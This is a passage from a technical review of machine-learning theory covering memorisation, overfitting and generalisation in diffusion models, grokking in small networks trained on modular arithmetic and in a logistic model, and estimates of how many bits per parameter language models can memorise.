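A diffusion model generates images or other data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, researchers add noise to the training examples and fit a denoiser, a function that estimates the noise in a noisy example. At a given noise level, the noisy example is

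u = ρx + τz,

where x is a training example, z is standard normal noise and ρ² + τ² = 1.

The training loss averages the squared error over the training examples and over all possible noise. In high dimensions, the denoiser that exactly minimises this loss behaves as if the nearest training example were the original. A diffusion model that uses this denoiser has memorised its training examples and reproduces them, whereas an exact fit in regression can be harmless.

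In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) analyse how a lazily trained wide network approaches this minimum. They replace the network with a kernel method, fit a separate denoiser at each noise level, and let the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in proportion. Training starts from zero, and training for time t has much the same effect as a ridge penalty of λ = d/t.

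#### From covariance to pure noise to copies

For penalties that are not too small, the fitted denoiser is a linear function of u plus a separate correction near each training example. The corrections come from the nonlinear part of the kernel, which played the same role for the facts. Along a direction in which the training data have variance s, the linear part estimates the noise by multiplying u by

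τ / (τ² + λ + ρ²sλ/(λ + c)),

where c measures the nonlinearity of the kernel. At a moderate penalty, the multiplier is smaller in directions where the data vary more. This makes sense, because more of u is signal there. If c is positive and λ goes to zero, the term containing s disappears and the multiplier becomes 1/τ in every direction. The linear part has then lost all information about the data and treats its whole input as noise. Near each training example, the correction cancels the resulting error, so the training loss still goes to zero.

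The test risk is the average squared error per coordinate on new noisy examples. Suppose the data have an average variance of 1 per coordinate. In the overfitted phase, the denoiser estimates the noise as u/τ = z + ρx/τ. The error is ρx/τ, so the test risk is ρ²/τ². At the memorising endpoint, the estimate is (u − ρxᵢ)/τ, where xᵢ is the nearest training example, and the error is ρ(x − xᵢ)/τ. Since x and xᵢ are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, the risk doubles to 2ρ²/τ². The table gives values for ρ² = 2/3, compared with a risk of 1 for always predicting zero noise.

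| Phase | Training time | Penalty | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Proportional to d | Fixed | Reaches its minimum, which is at least 0.67 for Gaussian data with equal variances |
| Overfitting | A higher power of d | A power of 1/d | 2 |
| Memorisation | Longer than any power of d | Smaller than any power of 1/d | 4 |

The harm from overfitting depends on the noise level. At ρ² = 0.1, where most of the input is noise, the risk plateaus at 0.11, while the best possible risk for the same Gaussian data is 0.10. At ρ² = 2/3, the overfitted denoiser is worse than one that always predicts zero.

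The endpoint depends on the order of the limits. If the size goes to infinity before the penalty goes to zero, the denoiser overfits and its risk is ρ²/τ². If the penalty goes to zero first, at a fixed size, the denoiser memorises and its risk is twice as high. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove the second value after a small correction to the output, without which the test risk can diverge. On the noisy training data, the two denoisers differ by an amount that is exponentially small in a power of d, so their training losses are nearly equal, which explains why training takes so long to get from one to the other.

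An overfitted denoiser does not necessarily generate copies of its training examples. As it generates a sample, the sample's path stays almost perpendicular to every training example, so it never enters the small regions where the corrections are active. The generated data are approximately Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on the training data and the training times. They lose non-Gaussian structure even if training stops at the best moment. The proof covers training times up to about d^(7/6), which include the start of overfitting, and Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect the result to hold for longer times.

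#### The norm does not blow up when overfitting begins

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues construct a denoiser whose training loss is a high power of 1/d and whose squared norm, for each output coordinate, is at most about d. Ridge regression minimises the sum of loss and penalty, so the sum for the ridge solution is no larger than the sum for this denoiser. The ridge solution's squared norm per output coordinate is therefore also at most about d for all the power-law penalties that the construction covers.

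The squared norm is of the same order in the generalisation phase. So the change from a good denoiser to an overfitted one is mainly a change in what the weights encode, and a blow-up in the norm cannot cause it. The bound does not extend to the memorising endpoint, so the norm could still jump or diverge there.

#### Training time and the size of the data set

Work from 2025 had already separated generalisation from memorisation by training time. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues report that Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found two timescales, both in a random-feature calculation and in experiments with other models. Models produce good samples after the first and start to memorise after the second, which grows in proportion to the number of training examples. A larger data set therefore leaves more time to stop training before memorisation starts. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart also found that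 memorisation starts only after long training, and proposed early stopping for overparameterised diffusion models.

The kernel theory also has a timescale proportional to n, but this is when the model overfits by fitting the corrections near each example. Copying takes longer than any power of d. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues argue that this distinction between overfitting and copying cannot appear in a model too limited to fit the training objective exactly. It is less clear whether real networks have the same long gap, since they learn features and share one set of weights across all noise levels.

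### Grokking: generalisation long after memorisation

In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but performs poorly on new data until, after much more training, it begins to generalise. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered it in 2022 in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. Many explanations attribute the delay to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and may slowly push the network from a large-norm memorising solution to a smaller-norm generalising one.

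#### A scaling study of 384 configurations

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tested how the training settings affect when a network moves from memorising to generalising. The networks had two hidden layers and were trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Kataria combined three widths, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and four training-set sizes, from 30% to 97% of all possible examples. Each run lasted up to 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 reached a test accuracy above 95%.

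For these 297 runs, the number of steps before generalisation approximately followed

T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width, D the fraction of examples used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data therefore made generalisation about four times faster, doubling the weight decay about 1.6 times, and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula explains 73% of the variance in log T. It leaves out the runs that never generalised, but a survival analysis of all 356 runs gave exponents of the same sign.

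Kataria tracked the weight norm in 20 runs, of which 14 had a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. The norm fell steadily throughout the delay and did not drop suddenly when test accuracy rose. Networks whose norms fell faster generalised sooner, but the norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would generalise.

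Kataria conjectures that the switch occurs when the ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. The data support this only loosely. The middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.31 to 0.54, so at least a quarter of the runs generalised at a ratio above the conjectured range. The exponents raise another difficulty. The optimiser, AdamW, multiplies the weights by about 1 − ηλ at each step. If this shrinkage alone set the timing, T would be proportional to 1/(ηλ) and both exponents would be −1, but the fitted exponents are only about half to two thirds of that.

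The study also reports a boundary at a weight decay of about 1. Above it, nearly all runs generalised, while at 0.1 fewer than 60% did. Kataria conjectures that weaker decay leaves the memorising solution stable. But only 192 configurations had a weight decay of 1 or more, so at least 105 of the 297 successful runs used weaker decay. More than half of the completed runs below the boundary still generalised. Weight decay clearly makes grokking faster and more likely, but it also directly lowers the norm. Separating the two effects would require controlling the norm itself, for example by holding it fixed during training.

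#### Grokking without weight decay

Beck and colleagues show that a falling norm is not necessary. Their logistic model, the one discussed earlier with an intercept and the same label for every example, has no weight decay, and its norm grows during training. It is equivalent to separating two classes that differ along one direction and have strong noise in all the others. The features have standard deviation σ and the score is xᵀw + b. The general solution is to let the intercept b grow until it outweighs everything else. The accuracy on new data is

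Φ(|b|/(σ‖w‖)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Perfect generalisation therefore requires the intercept to become infinitely large compared with the norm of the other weights.

Below a load of 2, some w classifies every training example correctly without the intercept. Both |b| and ‖w‖ then grow as log t, in a fixed ratio, and the accuracy never reaches 100%. With σ = 5, as in one of the experiments, the margins from Gardner's formula imply a final accuracy of about 53% at a load of 0.99, 58% at 1.5 and 89% at 1.9.

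Above a load of 2, only |b| grows without limit, so the accuracy eventually reaches 100%. Just above this threshold, though, the limit of ‖w‖ is very large. If σ is also large, w grows quickly towards its limit and fits nearly all the training labels before the intercept has grown much. Test accuracy stays low until |b| is large enough relative to σ‖w‖, and an accuracy of 95% requires a ratio of about 1.64. Since |b| grows only as log t, the waiting time increases roughly exponentially with the limit of ‖w‖. It diverges if the load approaches 2 from above and σ goes to infinity, but neither condition is enough alone.

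In this model, the norm contributes to the delay in generalisation because it determines how large the intercept must become. The limiting norm changes sharply with the load, but in a single run near the threshold, the norm has almost stopped changing by the time generalisation begins. The growing ratio of intercept to norm triggers the improvement.

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs near a critical point. As another example, they cite their earlier work on linear regression, where the delay diverges logarithmically near a load of 1. When they let the two classes vary along the direction that separates them, test accuracy still improved late but no longer reached 100%. The conjecture remains unproved for networks that learn features, including those trained on modular arithmetic.

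### How much a language model can memorise

For language models, memorisation is measured by the amount of information stored rather than the number of examples. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) first trained transformers on uniformly random data. Such data contain no pattern to generalise, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised rose with the size of the data set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models. At that rate, their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, can store about 675 megabytes.

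The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with small transformers of six widths, in 96 training runs, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. These values are the most that training stored at the data-set sizes tested, so the architecture might be able to hold more. For comparison, a linear classifier with a capacity of two random labels per weight stores two bits per weight. That value is a theoretical maximum for infinitely large models, whereas the transformer figures also depend on how well the training algorithm finds a solution.

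Morris and colleagues then trained language models on data sets of increasing size. The models memorised until their capacity was full. "Unintended memorisation" is the information a model holds about particular examples beyond what general patterns explain. With more data, it decreased as the models began to generalise. Morris and colleagues also call this change grokking, but it occurs as the data set grows, whereas in modular arithmetic grokking occurs as training continues on the same data.

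A plausible explanation is that a model that cannot memorise every example can lower its loss further only by using patterns that many examples share. But the rules-and-facts results show that a model can learn a rule without running out of capacity. Kernel models with unlimited capacity for facts learn the rule while memorising the facts, and their generalisation improves smoothly with more data.

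Counting stored bits does not measure the weight norm. But language models train on cross-entropy, so the logistic theory suggests that their norm might keep growing on data sets below capacity and settle on those above it, as it does for a linear classifier. Measuring the norm over long training runs with very little weight decay, on data sets on both sides of capacity, would test this.
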